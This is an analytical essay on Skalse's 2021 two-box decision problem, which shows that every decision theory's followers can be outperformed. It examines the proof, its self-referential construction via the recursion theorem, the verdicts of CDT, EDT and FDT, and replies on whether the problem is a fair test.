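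In a later online discussion, someone defended the search for fair classes as productive, because one class leads to CDT and another to TDT, and each shows what its theory is good at. They regarded finding a practical algorithm for an unfair world as a separate task. The defense seems right for action-determined and decision-determined problems, where the definition of the class explains why the theory succeeds. It is less clear what we would learn from a class defined only by excluding every box that refers to a theory we like.

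Another participant hoped that unfair problems would not require any sacrifice. If one theory does well on one class of problems and a second does well on the rest, an agent could identify which class it faces and apply the appropriate theory. This might work if the classes are fixed in advance. But the combined procedure is also a decision theory, so a predictor can simulate it and put the prize in the box that its followers are least likely to take.

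## Skalse's box as a problem case for any decision theory, 2021

The ten-box problem of 2012 suggested that every decision theory has some problem in which its followers do badly, but it relied on exact probabilities and a particular way of breaking ties. Skalse replaced it with a problem that has two boxes and a single condition, and gave a proof that covers every possible verdict.

A decision maker may take either of two boxes, but not both. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and it is empty if a decision theory, XDT, permits taking it in this problem. Otherwise it contains $2,000. The decision maker knows this rule. Skalse calls the problem DP(XDT), where XDT can be any decision theory. In DP(CDT), for instance, the contents of the opaque box depend on what CDT permits.

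Skalse gives a proof by contradiction, first supposing that followers of XDT do at least as well as any other agent in every fair decision problem, then constructing a rival theory, YDT, whose followers do better in DP(XDT).

### The three cases

Suppose XDT permits only the transparent box. Then the opaque box contains $2,000, but every follower of XDT gets $1,000. If YDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get $2,000.

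If XDT permits only the opaque box, that box is empty and followers of XDT get nothing. A theory YDT that recommends the transparent box would then get its followers $1,000.

If XDT permits taking either box, the opaque one is again empty. A follower of XDT can comply with the theory by taking the transparent box and getting $1,000, or by taking the opaque box and getting nothing. If YDT recommends the transparent box, all its followers get $1,000.

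| XDT permits | Opaque box | A follower of XDT gets | YDT recommends | A follower of YDT gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | The opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | The transparent box | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | The transparent box | $1,000 |

YDT's recommendation depends on what XDT permits, so YDT is not one fixed theory. It doesn't have to be a sensible theory, as long as it gives the better advice in this one problem.

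If the transparent box holds *a* and the opaque box holds *b* when full, followers of XDT fall short by *b* − *a* in the first case and by *a* in the second. The problem works for any positive *a* and any larger *b*. Skalse's figures make the two shortfalls equal.

Skalse doesn't consider the option of taking neither box, but adding it doesn't change the result. If XDT permits taking the opaque box, someone can comply with XDT and get nothing while $1,000 is available. If it doesn't, nobody can comply with XDT and get more than $1,000, although $2,000 is available.

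### What the proof assumes

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. This excludes ratificationism, but not Andy Egan's refinement of it, lexical ratificationism. If a theory permits neither box, it doesn't permit the opaque one, so that box contains $2,000. But nobody can take a box and comply with the theory, so no follower has a payoff to compare with anyone else's, and the theory avoids being outperformed only because it gives no guidance.

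Skalse also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the problem is fair. DP(XDT) is fair under a literal reading of the definition in Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* (2017), because anyone who takes the opaque box gets its contents, regardless of why they took it. Someone who rejects the assumption of fairness can accept the calculations in the table and still deny that they count against XDT.

The proof starts from what XDT permits and derives what each person gets. It does not use the fact that the decision maker knows the rule. Her knowledge matters at an earlier stage, because it affects what a particular theory permits.

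### Correcting the tied case

Skalse's treatment of the third case, which allows agents to randomise, contains two slips. Skalse represents what XDT permits as a set *S* of probabilities with which an agent may take the opaque box. If *S* contains only 0, she must take the transparent box, and if it contains only 1, the opaque one. Any other non-empty set counts as a tie.

The first slip is in the notation, where Skalse introduces *p* as the probability of taking the opaque box but then describes a follower of XDT who takes the *transparent* box with probability *p*. The second is in a later remark about a theory that permits taking either box and allows an agent to take the opaque one with certainty. Skalse writes that the opaque box then contains $2,000, but under the problem's rule it is empty because XDT permits taking it.

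Someone who follows a tied theory can do as well as anyone else, as the remark was meant to concede, but only by taking the transparent box.

To correct the argument, let *q* always be the probability of taking the opaque box. If *S* contains any *q* above 0, a follower may end up with the opaque box without violating XDT. It is natural to say that XDT then permits taking it, so the box is empty. On average, the follower gets

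(1 − *q*) × $1,000 + *q* × $0 = $1,000 − *q* × $1,000

Someone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. In a tie, *S* contains some *q* above 0, so an agent can always comply with XDT and do worse on average than a follower of YDT. If *S* also contains 0, a follower of XDT may take the transparent box for certain, and then nobody does better than she does.

One could instead say that XDT permits taking the opaque box only if it allows an agent to take that box with certainty. Under this reading, the box would be full if XDT required a fair coin toss. Its followers would get $1,500 on average, while someone who took the opaque box would get $2,000. If XDT allows taking the opaque box with certainty, the box is empty and anyone who takes it gets nothing. So the conclusion holds on either reading.

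However, the conclusion is only that following XDT doesn't guarantee doing as well as anyone else. In a tie, some of its followers may still do so. Requiring only that a theory always permit some option that does as well as anyone else's would be too weak a standard, because a theory that permitted every option in every problem would meet it and be useless as advice.

### How to fill the box

To set up DP(XDT), someone only has to work out what XDT permits, without predicting or examining the decision maker.

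XDT needs a description of the problem as its input, but this description has to mention XDT's output for the same description. A text can't contain a complete copy of itself along with anything else, because it would be longer than itself.

Computer programs present the same difficulty, and Stephen Kleene published a solution in 1938, now called the recursion theorem. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, explains that the theorem lets a programmer write as if there were an instruction, "GetSelf", that gives a program its own code. The program doesn't store all its code. It reconstructs it, using two parts:

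1. Part A contains a copy of part B's code and passes it to part B.
2. Part B takes any code it receives, writes a short program that outputs that code, and puts this short program in front of it.

When part B receives its own code, the short program it writes is part A. The result is A followed by B, which is the code of the whole program. A longer program can use the same method to obtain its own code and then do further calculations with it.

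A program for filling Skalse's box could therefore follow the steps given earlier for the boxes of 2012, with one addition. It would first reconstruct its own code and include it in the announcement as the procedure that determines what is in the opaque box. The program would then run XDT on this announcement, fill the box, and give the same announcement to the decision maker. The announcement describes exactly how the program filled the box without stating the result.

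The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* notes that a program that outputs its own code may seem impossible, because one would apparently have to know the code before writing it. The recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist, but not that a program built this way will finish. If XDT ran the box-filling program to find out what was in the box, it would start the same endless regress as in the problems of 2012. There is no general way to check for this in advance, because Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

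So Skalse's construction requires XDT to finish on this particular announcement. This is a modest requirement for a theory meant to guide choices, since a calculation that never finishes doesn't help the decision maker. But the construction also requires XDT to be a procedure that somebody can carry out. The person filling the box couldn't run a theory that consisted only of the instruction "do whatever is best given all the logical facts".

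One of Hadzilacos's proofs is closely parallel. Suppose a program D could correctly determine, for any program and input, whether the program accepts that input. One could then write a program that obtains its own code, runs D on it, and does the opposite of what D predicts. D would be wrong about this program, so D can't exist.

Skalse's box uses the same diagonal construction, but XDT is not impossible. It produces a verdict, and the box is then full or empty. The contradiction arises only when we add the claim that following XDT always pays at least as well as anything else. That claim has the same role in Skalse's proof as the claim that D is always correct has in Hadzilacos's.

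But a follower of XDT can't know everything before XDT makes its recommendation. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a choice between a sure payoff of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure payoff, and 0 otherwise. These are the payoffs for a follower of XDT in DP(XDT), divided by $2,000. The paper shows that an agent who knew every logical fact, including its own choice, could not also choose optimally.

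### Beliefs, patches and the rival's own box

CDT and EDT need an agent's credences before they can recommend anything, so what CDT permits in this problem is undefined until those credences are specified. Skalse therefore describes a version that specifies a prior (the agent's credences before receiving any evidence) as well as a theory. In DP(ZDT, *D*), the opaque box contains $2,000 if the theory ZDT doesn't permit agents with prior *D* to take the box, and is empty otherwise.

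This version applies to theories that depend on credences, but it affects fewer of their followers. Suppose CDT permits agents with prior *D* to take only the transparent box, so the opaque box is full. A follower of CDT with a different prior may be more confident that it is full. CDT may then recommend taking it, and she gets $2,000. The argument shows only that followers with the named prior can do worse than someone else. A person can choose a prior and fill the box without knowing who will come. But to be sure that the problem affects a particular follower of CDT, they have to know her prior, which makes the box less independent of the chooser than it first seemed.

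An obvious response to DP(XDT) is to amend XDT to give better advice there. For the tied case, Skalse considers XDT+, which agrees with XDT everywhere except in DP(XDT), where it breaks the tie. (Skalse has it recommend the opaque box, which repeats the earlier slip; it should recommend the transparent one.) Followers of XDT+ then do as well as anyone in DP(XDT). But DP(XDT+) is a different problem, in which the contents depend on what XDT+ permits. The amendment doesn't apply there, so the three cases arise again.

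A more ambitious amendment would cover all such boxes. It would require followers to take the transparent box whenever the contents of the other depend on the theory itself. A theory can refer to itself in this way, by the same method that lets a program obtain its own code. The amended theory would then permit only the transparent box in its own problem, so the opaque box would contain $2,000. If the unamended theory permitted taking either box, the amendment would keep careless followers from taking an empty one, but the $2,000 it adds would be available only to people who don't follow the theory. No theory can get its followers more than $1,000 in its own problem, because the opaque box contains $2,000 only if they aren't permitted to take it.

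The theory that beats XDT has the same weakness. Take two crude rules, one that always takes the transparent box and one that always takes the opaque box:

| | Box that depends on "always transparent" | Box that depends on "always opaque" |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the opaque box | $2,000 | Nothing |
| A follower of "always transparent" gets | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| A follower of "always opaque" gets | $2,000 | $0 |

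Each rule beats the other in one of the problems. This fits a reply in an online discussion, *Omega gives you a choice of either $1 or $X*, to a similar argument that no theory can be optimal. The reply was that an agent who wins in a problem designed to defeat the supposedly best agent fails somewhere else as a result. Which agent is better overall then depends on the problems they are likely to face.

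A rival theory doesn't have to fail elsewhere, however. Suppose XDT recommends the transparent box in DP(XDT), and YDT makes the same recommendations as XDT except that it recommends the opaque box in this problem. YDT's followers do better than XDT's here and equally well in any other problem whose payoffs depend only on how people choose in that problem. In DP(YDT), someone else can still do better than YDT's followers, but XDT's followers can't, because they make the same choices there. One can improve on YDT in the same way, then on the resulting theory, and so on, without ever reaching a best one.

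These improvements may be worth very little. If nobody ever meets DP(XDT), followers of XDT and its copy do equally well all their lives. So the part of the reply about likely problems still stands. A theory could be the best one to follow over a lifetime even though some possible box would defeat it.

### Being outperformed and being mistaken

If these problems are fair, Skalse's argument shows that no theory which always permits at least one option can guarantee that its followers do at least as well as everyone else in all of them. The box where a theory's followers do worse can differ from theory to theory. In DP(XDT), followers of some theory other than XDT do as well as anyone can.

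The stronger claim that every decision theory is mistaken requires the further assumption that followers of a correct theory never do worse than anyone else. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, cite Skalse but reject this standard as unrealistic, since a problem can reward people for using a different theory. They think a theory faces a more serious objection if it leads people to lose money when they could have walked away without losing any.

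They argue that CDT does this in a problem they call Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her prediction is 75% likely to be right. She predicted that he would buy at most one box, so at least one contains money. His credences that each box contains money therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. According to CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing money, so he loses $0.25 on average. EDT recommends buying neither.

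The objection applies to CDT but not to EDT, so it could be a reason to prefer EDT. Skalse's box gives no such reason by itself, because a version of it can be built for every theory. A follower of XDT also pays nothing to play, and leaves with $1,000 if XDT recommends the transparent box.

One can also resist the stronger claim by denying that a decision theory should be judged by how well its followers do. The essay *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* takes this view, much as MacAskill did, and imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT.

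That defence works less well for Skalse's box. The imagined government punishes people for their beliefs, whatever they choose, whereas a follower of XDT gets $1,000 in the first case because she takes the transparent box. She would have got $2,000 from the opaque box, and she knew the rule that put the money there. A defender of XDT has to explain why taking the transparent box was still the sensible decision.

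## What changes when the decision maker knows how the box was filled

Skalse stipulates that the decision maker knows the rule for filling the opaque box, which holds $2,000 unless XDT permits taking it. The proof doesn't need this assumption, but CDT's and EDT's verdicts may depend on it, because someone who knows the rule may be able to work out what is inside. Skalse doesn't derive what CDT, EDT or FDT would permit here, so the derivations below, which apply each theory's formula to the box, go beyond Skalse's text except where noted.

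### CDT when the agent doesn't know the rule

Let *q* now be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full, and no longer the probability that she takes it. CDT treats the contents as fixed, so

U(opaque) = *q* × $2,000

U(transparent) = $1,000

CDT recommends the opaque box when 2,000*q* exceeds 1,000, which happens when *q* is above 1/2. It recommends the transparent box when *q* is below 1/2 and permits either when *q* is exactly 1/2.

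For someone who doesn't know the rule, this is an ordinary bet. If most of the closed boxes she has seen were empty, *q* might be 0.3. The opaque box is then worth $600 to her, and CDT recommends the transparent one. Whoever filled the box applied CDT to her credences, got the same answer, and put $2,000 inside. If *q* had been 0.7, the opaque box would have been worth $1,400 to her, CDT would have recommended it, and she would have found it empty. Either way, she gets $1,000 less than she could have.

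She has a good excuse, because the contents would surprise her. Lewis had granted that a surprise can make any theory's followers miss a reward. Skalse similarly allows that buying a lottery ticket isn't rational even if the ticket happens to win, but adds that this excuse doesn't apply directly to the box, because the decision maker's information logically entails what is inside.

### CDT when she knows the rule and CDT's output

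Now let her know both the rule and what CDT permits someone with her credences to do. If she knows that the box is full, *q* is 1, so CDT recommends taking it, and therefore it is empty. If she knows that the box is empty, *q* is 0, so CDT recommends leaving it, and therefore it is full. Being less certain doesn't help:

| Her credence *q* | CDT permits | The opaque box holds | The accurate credence |
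|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Only the transparent box | $2,000 | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Both boxes | Nothing | 0 |
| Above 1/2 | Only the opaque box | Nothing | 0 |

The first and last columns never agree, so there is no fixed point. A description of the problem is inconsistent if it says that the decision maker knows the rule and CDT's output, and that the box depends on her own credences.

The middle row depends on how the rule treats ties. If the box were empty only when CDT *recommended* taking it, the box would be full at *q* = 1/2, and the accurate credence would be 1 instead of 0. If the person filling the box tossed a fair coin whenever CDT permitted both options, a credence of 1/2 would be accurate. Each box would then be worth $1,000 on average, and nobody could expect to do better without seeing the coin.

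A similar loop occurs in the problem Death in Damascus. Death has perfectly predicted which city an agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. Whichever city the agent expects to be in, CDT recommends the other. In James Joyce's solution, the agent adjusts their beliefs until they are 50.05% confident of staying in Damascus, which makes the two cities look equally good. This doesn't work for Skalse's box. The two boxes look equally good when *q* is 1/2, but CDT then permits both, so the opaque one is certainly empty.

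Another way out is to deny that CDT has any advice for people with inaccurate credences. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, argues against the common presumption that decision theory is concerned only with the credences people have, not the ones they should have. If the presumption is right, CDT has a verdict for every value of *q*, and the agent's beliefs are at fault. If CDT instead advises only people whose credences are accurate, it permits nothing here, because no credence is accurate. Because it doesn't permit the opaque box, that box is full. Anyone who follows this argument then has an accurate credence of 1, so CDT recommends the opaque box to her, and the contradiction returns, much as the Strengthened Liar does.

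### Whose credences, and when

The contradiction arises even if the agent doesn't follow CDT. She might choose by superstition while somebody fills the box by applying CDT to her credences. If she knew what was in the box, that knowledge would still determine what CDT permits her to do, and the box would have to contain the opposite of what she knew.

A bystander can know everything about the box if their credences play no part in filling it. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) contains a theorem that similarly separates the person whose credences determine the best box from the person who chooses. Emma has credences about which of *n* boxes Dan will take. A predictor, Omega, computes those credences and makes the lowest-numbered box with a credence of at most 1/*n* the best one. With ten boxes, Emma can work out which is best and is at least 90% confident that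 Dan will choose a worse one. Her beliefs are consistent because Dan makes the choice. If Omega used Dan's own credences, and Dan knew he would take whichever box was best, he would be nearly certain of taking that box, so his credence would exceed 1/*n* and the box could not be the best.

The result also depends on when the person filling the box consults the agent's credences. If *q* was 0.3 on Monday, CDT permitted only the transparent box, so the opaque box was full by Monday evening. When the agent learns this on Tuesday, *q* rises to 1, CDT recommends the opaque box, and she gets $2,000. To prevent this, the box's contents have to depend on the credences she will have when she chooses. Skalse's version with a named prior seems to work this way, since the contents depend on what a theory permits agents with that prior to do in this very problem, where they know the rule.

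### What EDT and FDT recommend

Now let the contents depend on EDT. The agent knows the rule and is sure that she will do only what EDT permits, but she hasn't worked out what that is, and she gives some credence to taking each box. Conditional on taking the opaque box, she believes that EDT permits taking it, so she believes it is empty:

V(opaque) = $0

V(transparent) = $1,000

EDT therefore recommends the transparent box. The opaque box is full, and she leaves $2,000 in it.

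She doesn't have to be completely sure of following EDT. Let *s* be her credence, conditional on taking the opaque box, that EDT permits taking it. Then V(opaque) is (1 − *s*) × $2,000, which is less than $1,000 whenever *s* is above 1/2.

FDT gives the same verdict when the opaque box's contents depend on what FDT permits. If a follower of FDT supposes that her decision procedure yields the opaque box, then FDT permits taking it, so the box is empty and she gets nothing. If she supposes that the procedure yields the transparent box, she gets $1,000. Skalse presents essentially this comparison as a reason someone might give for thinking that XDT, whatever theory it is, should recommend the transparent box.

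Neither argument works under CDT, because taking the opaque box might be evidence that CDT permits it but wouldn't cause CDT to permit it. So CDT's verdict depends only on *q*, even for someone who knows that she follows CDT.

FDT's verdict depends on exactly what its followers suppose. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why they have to suppose something about the output of a mathematical function. He suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A*" instead, and doesn't see why it would matter if such agents didn't follow FDT. It matters for this box because, if I suppose only that I am the kind of agent who takes the opaque box and leave open whether I follow FDT, then FDT's output and the box's contents can both stay the same. My choice would then depend on *q* again.

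### When she learns what she will choose

Suppose a follower of CDT knows both the rule and that she follows CDT. If she learns that she will take the opaque box, she can infer that CDT permits it and that it is empty, so she would rather take the transparent one. If she learns that she will take the transparent box, and she can rule out a tie, she can infer that the opaque box is full and would rather take that one. So neither option passes ratificationism's test. But if she has no idea which theory she follows, she may learn nothing about the box from her choice, in which case *q* and CDT's verdict stay the same.

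Adversarial Offer, the problem with the two $1 boxes, is different because the seller has predicted this particular buyer. The buyer's choice is therefore evidence about what the boxes contain, whatever theory he follows. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that even a follower of CDT, once he has paid his dollar, agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. Before choosing, however, he could consistently think each box had a 50% chance of containing money.

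For EDT, the result depends on what she would conclude if she found herself taking the opaque box. She might have slipped, in which case EDT recommends the transparent box and the opaque one is full. Or she might have misjudged what EDT recommends, in which case the opaque box is empty. Suppose she is 99% confident that EDT recommends the transparent box and 1% confident that it recommends the opaque one, and that she fails to follow EDT once in a thousand choices. Conditional on taking the opaque box, the probability of a slip is then only about 9%:

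0.99 × 0.001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The opaque box is therefore worth about $180 to her under EDT, although she is 99% confident that it contains $2,000. EDT still recommends the transparent box, so her confidence is well placed. Under CDT, the same credences would make the opaque box worth $1,980. So a decision maker who follows EDT can have a stable and nearly accurate belief about what the box contains, while one who follows CDT can't.

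This stability is fragile. If she slips once in every 50 choices, the probability of a slip rises to about 67%, the opaque box is worth about $1,340, and EDT recommends it. The box is then empty, and her 99% confidence is badly wrong. The same happens if she is certain of EDT's output but thinks there is any chance of a slip.

It's also unclear whether this stability counts in EDT's favor. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar case against EDT, in which an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she believes that she nearly always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence of a cosmic ray, so EDT recommends the $1. In both cases, the agent turns down the larger sum because taking it would be a bad sign.

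Complete certainty about her own choice leads to a different problem, because EDT excludes any option to which she gives a credence of 0. If she is certain she will take the transparent box, EDT excludes the opaque one and the verdict is unchanged. But if she is certain she will take the opaque box, EDT excludes the transparent one and permits only the opaque box. That box is empty, as she expects, so she gets nothing even though she could see $1,000 in the transparent box.

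Gaifman would not let her use any credence about her own choice as a reason. Joyce's principle of evidential autonomy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is less strict. Under this principle, a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to her earlier evidence about them. She could therefore keep some credence that she will choose each option, but she would then have to compare slips with misjudgements again.

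FDT recommends the transparent box whatever the decision maker learns. Even if she knows that FDT recommends it, that she will take it, and that the opaque box holds $2,000, she evaluates taking the opaque box by supposing that FDT had a different output and that the box was therefore empty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same result in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where FDT recommends leaving the extra $1,000 even when the agent can see the $1 million.

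Many decision theorists would regard this as a serious drawback of staying consistent. Spencer and Wells say in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that decision theory's task is easy when an agent knows what each option would bring, because she may then choose an option if and only if no other would bring more. A follower of FDT could accept this principle but deny that the opaque box would have brought her $2,000, even though the money is in the box and anyone else who took it would get it.

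### Four pieces of knowledge

The sentence at the end of Skalse's description gives the agent only one of the four pieces of knowledge used above. They do different work:

| What the agent knows | Needed for a follower's loss? | Needed for the contradiction? | Needed for a rival to get $2,000 on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| The named theory's output | No | Yes | Yes |
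| Which theory she follows | No | No | No |
| Her own coming choice | No | No | No |

An agent can lose money without knowing how the box was filled, because the payoff depends on what XDT permits and what the agent takes. A follower of CDT who had never heard of the rule still missed $1,000.

The contradiction arises only if the decision maker knows both the rule for filling the box and the output of the theory named in that rule, and only if the theory responds to known payoffs. If the theory always picks the transparent box, for example, its followers can know everything and still take their $1,000. A decision maker who hasn't been told the theory's output can sometimes infer it from knowing which theory she follows and what she will do. If she knows that she follows CDT and that she will take the opaque box, she can infer that CDT permits taking it.

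Spencer and Wells define an ideal agent as one who is logically omniscient and knows all about her own beliefs and desires. Once she learns the rule, she can work out CDT's output, so the problem with CDT's box becomes inconsistent for her. An agent who isn't logically omniscient can know the rule without yet knowing the output.

This limits Skalse's remark about the lottery ticket. A follower of CDT may have information that entails what is in the box, but she can't have inferred the contents and still have the credences they depend on. If she hasn't inferred them, she still has an excuse, though a weaker one than someone who never heard the rule. A follower of FDT who knows that the box is full has no such excuse and has to defend the choice itself.

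Newcomb's problem doesn't have this difficulty. Neal requires participants to believe that they know everything about the setup except the prediction. He also requires that nothing else they know, including how their deliberation is going, should change their credence that the prediction is correct given what they choose. In EDT's box, the corresponding credence does change. A follower's credence that the box is full, given that she takes it, is 0 while she is sure she will comply with EDT but hasn't worked out what it recommends. It rises to 1 once she is certain that EDT recommends the transparent box and thinks that only a slip could lead her to take the other.

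A follower of a rival theory can collect the $2,000 by luck or superstition, but to do it on purpose she needs to know the rule for filling the box and have some idea of what the theory in that rule recommends. If a follower of CDT faces EDT's box and is only 60% confident that EDT forbids taking it, the box is worth $1,200 to her, which is enough to justify taking it. She doesn't need to know that she follows CDT or what she is about to do.

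Before anyone has worked out EDT's output, the rival and the follower of EDT may both be 60% confident that the box is full. Conditional on taking the box, the rival's credence stays at 60%, but the follower's falls to 0 because she is sure that she does only what EDT permits. Skalse notes that followers of different theories will differ in this way if they know which theory they follow, and asks whether they then face the same decision problem.

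## Replies to Skalse on whether the box is a legitimate test, from 2021

A defender of XDT can call the box an unfair problem, deny that followers of XDT and YDT face the same problem, or maintain that XDT gives the right advice even though its followers end up poorer. Skalse discusses all three replies and thinks the last two might be satisfactory, but finds it hard to say exactly what they commit us to.

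### Excluding the box as unfair

Excluding the box requires a principle, and Skalse points out that the obvious ones don't apply. The problem is winnable, since the decision maker is free to take whichever box holds more. It also doesn't pay people for following a particular theory. A follower of XDT who took a full opaque box by mistake would get $2,000, just like anyone else. Nobody has to predict the decision maker, so doubts about whether Newcomb's predictor is possible aren't a reason to exclude the box.

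A principle that instead excluded every problem whose payoffs depend on what a theory permits would be too broad. It would exclude a fair exam question that gives a student a mark for correctly writing down what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. The principle would have to exclude only problems whose payoffs depend on what a theory permits *in that same problem*. That would exclude the box, but it only describes what is unusual about the box and doesn't explain why we should excuse a theory that does badly there.

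### The defence that other people had better options

Two-boxers usually explain the one-boxers' wealth by saying that the predictor gave them better options. James Joyce defended this explanation in 1999, and Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops it with a variant in which the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if an observer who looked at the chooser's eyes judged them to be blue, and nothing otherwise. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but would have had another $1,000 each month by taking both boxes. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are in Blue's position, with some feature of the brain in place of blue eyes.

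Wells still thinks riches can be evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. Suppose that each month a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and people may take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it. Watson always takes it for nothing and Dudley always pays, so on average Watson gains $1,000 a month and Dudley loses $2,000. They face the same odds, so Dudley does worse only because of his own choices.

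Skalse argues that XDT's followers can't use the two-boxers' defence, because the contents of the box and the effects of taking it are the same for everyone. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers could still take the same $2,000 as everyone else. By Wells's standard, this makes the box a better test than Newcomb's problem.

But people can have the same opportunities without the richer ones being more rational. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once, to decide whether to put $2,000 in an opaque box or leave it empty, and it lands heads. A thousand people who know the setup but not the result can each take either the box or a sure $1,100. The sensible ones take the $1,100 and end up with less than the reckless ones, who get $2,000. Wells's example avoids this difficulty because somebody tosses the coin again every month, so the long-run results match what the players should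 expect. Skalse's box, however, holds the same amount every time, so a follower of XDT who hasn't worked out what XDT recommends can still plead ignorance, though she can't complain that others had better options.

Gallow offers two-boxers a different defence, in a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe eventually proposes judging people by the wealth their choices create rather than the wealth they have afterwards, much as we wouldn't call an heir a good investor just for being rich. The wealth a choice creates is what it brings minus what the alternative would have brought. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000, however much the predictor left.

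If we use the actual contents of Skalse's box, this doesn't help XDT either. Leaving a full box destroys $1,000, and taking it creates $1,000. But Chloe uses the chooser's own credences, conditional on the choice. Consider a follower of XDT who is sure that she complies with the theory, hasn't worked out what it recommends, and has ruled out a tie:

| If she takes | The opaque box is | She gets | The other box would have brought | Her loss |
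|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transparent box | Full | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| The opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Both choices destroy $1,000, so she can say she couldn't have avoided the loss. Chloe says the same about a similar game with two doors.

This defence depends on the amounts. If a full box held $3,000, leaving it would destroy $2,000, while taking an empty box would still destroy $1,000. Chloe's rule would then favour the opaque box, although the chooser expects it to be empty if she takes it. Gallow's dialogue includes a similar case. Envelope Y contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor forecast that the player would take Y. On average, taking X brings $10 and destroys $10, whereas taking Y brings $20 and destroys $70. Chloe says she must take X, and Erica calls this silly.

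### Do the two followers face the same problem?

Erica also has to explain why Fred ended up richer than she did in an earlier game with two transparent boxes. She saw that hers was empty, while Fred saw a million in his and left the extra $1,000 behind. She doesn't think this shows that he was more rational, because he had different evidence and so faced a different choice.

A defender of XDT might similarly say that followers of XDT and YDT face different problems. But because both have seen the same things, the defender has to find some other difference. Skalse therefore distinguishes three ways in which two situations can be equivalent. They are *physically equivalent* if they have the same possible states and options, and each option has the same consequences and utilities. They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents observe the same things before choosing. And they are *epistemically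 equivalent* if the agents' credences in every proposition match when they choose.

Followers of XDT and YDT are in physically and experientially equivalent situations at the box. But if they know which theory they follow, their situations aren't epistemically equivalent, because they have different credences conditional on taking the opaque box. If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, the box doesn't show that YDT outperforms XDT in any single problem.

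Skalse notes that this requirement would also exclude some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT who knows that she will one-box is about 99% confident that the million is there, while a follower of CDT who knows that she will two-box is about 1% confident. They would face different problems, so we couldn't use the million that one of them wins to judge the other's theory. The comparison would be legitimate only between people who can't foresee their own choices.

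Taken literally, the requirement excludes even more. If one person follows CDT, another doesn't, and both know this about themselves, they disagree about the proposition "I follow CDT", so we couldn't compare them even when they are deciding whether to take an umbrella. The requirement has to be limited to relevant propositions, and one natural way to do this is to consider only credences in the states conditional on each option. This is close to Neal's condition on what participants in Newcomb's problem may know about themselves, which has to hold for followers of the theories being tested.

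This narrower requirement admits Newcomb's problem and excludes the box. The table uses the earlier example of a follower of EDT who is 99% confident that EDT's box is full and slips once in a thousand choices:

| | Credence that the opaque box is full | The same, given that she takes only that box |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, follower of EDT | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Newcomb's problem, follower of CDT | 0.01 | 0.99 |
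| EDT's box, follower of EDT | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| EDT's box, follower of CDT | 0.99 | 0.99 |

So a defender of EDT can require only the conditional credences to match, which keeps Newcomb's problem as a test and rules out EDT's box. But CDT evaluates options with the credences in the first column, so a causal decision theorist could insist that these have to match, which would exclude Newcomb's problem and admit EDT's box. It's hard to see how to choose between the two requirements without already having a view about which theory is right.

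### Slezak's rejection of Newcomb's problem

Some philosophers would willingly give up Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) argued that the problem has no right answer because it is a disguised paradox of self-reference. He took up a late remark by Richard Jeffrey, who no longer regarded Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem and compared such cases to Escher's staircase, which always goes up but returns to where it started.

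Slezak represents the problem with two sentences, "I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts" and "The demon predicts whatever I choose." Together they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose, which resembles the Liar paradox. He thinks the predictor hides the fact that the agent is playing against herself.

The first sentence isn't part of Newcomb's problem. An agent can one-box after a forecast of one-boxing, or two-box after a forecast of two-boxing, without contradicting anything or needing to surprise the predictor. The sentence would be true of the contrary person described earlier, who does the opposite of what the predictor forecast when both boxes are transparent. It also nearly describes a follower of CDT who knows what is in CDT's box, since whatever she knows about CDT's output gives her a reason to do the opposite. Slezak's diagnosis of Newcomb's problem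 therefore seems to fit Skalse's box better.

Slezak also proposed a way to run Newcomb's problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp can detect activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, so a machine could fill the box in that interval. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between the prediction and the choice, because participants need time to think after the contents of the box are final. A causal decision theorist might add that if the detected activity is already part of the decision, then the decision causes the money to be there, and CDT recommends one-boxing.

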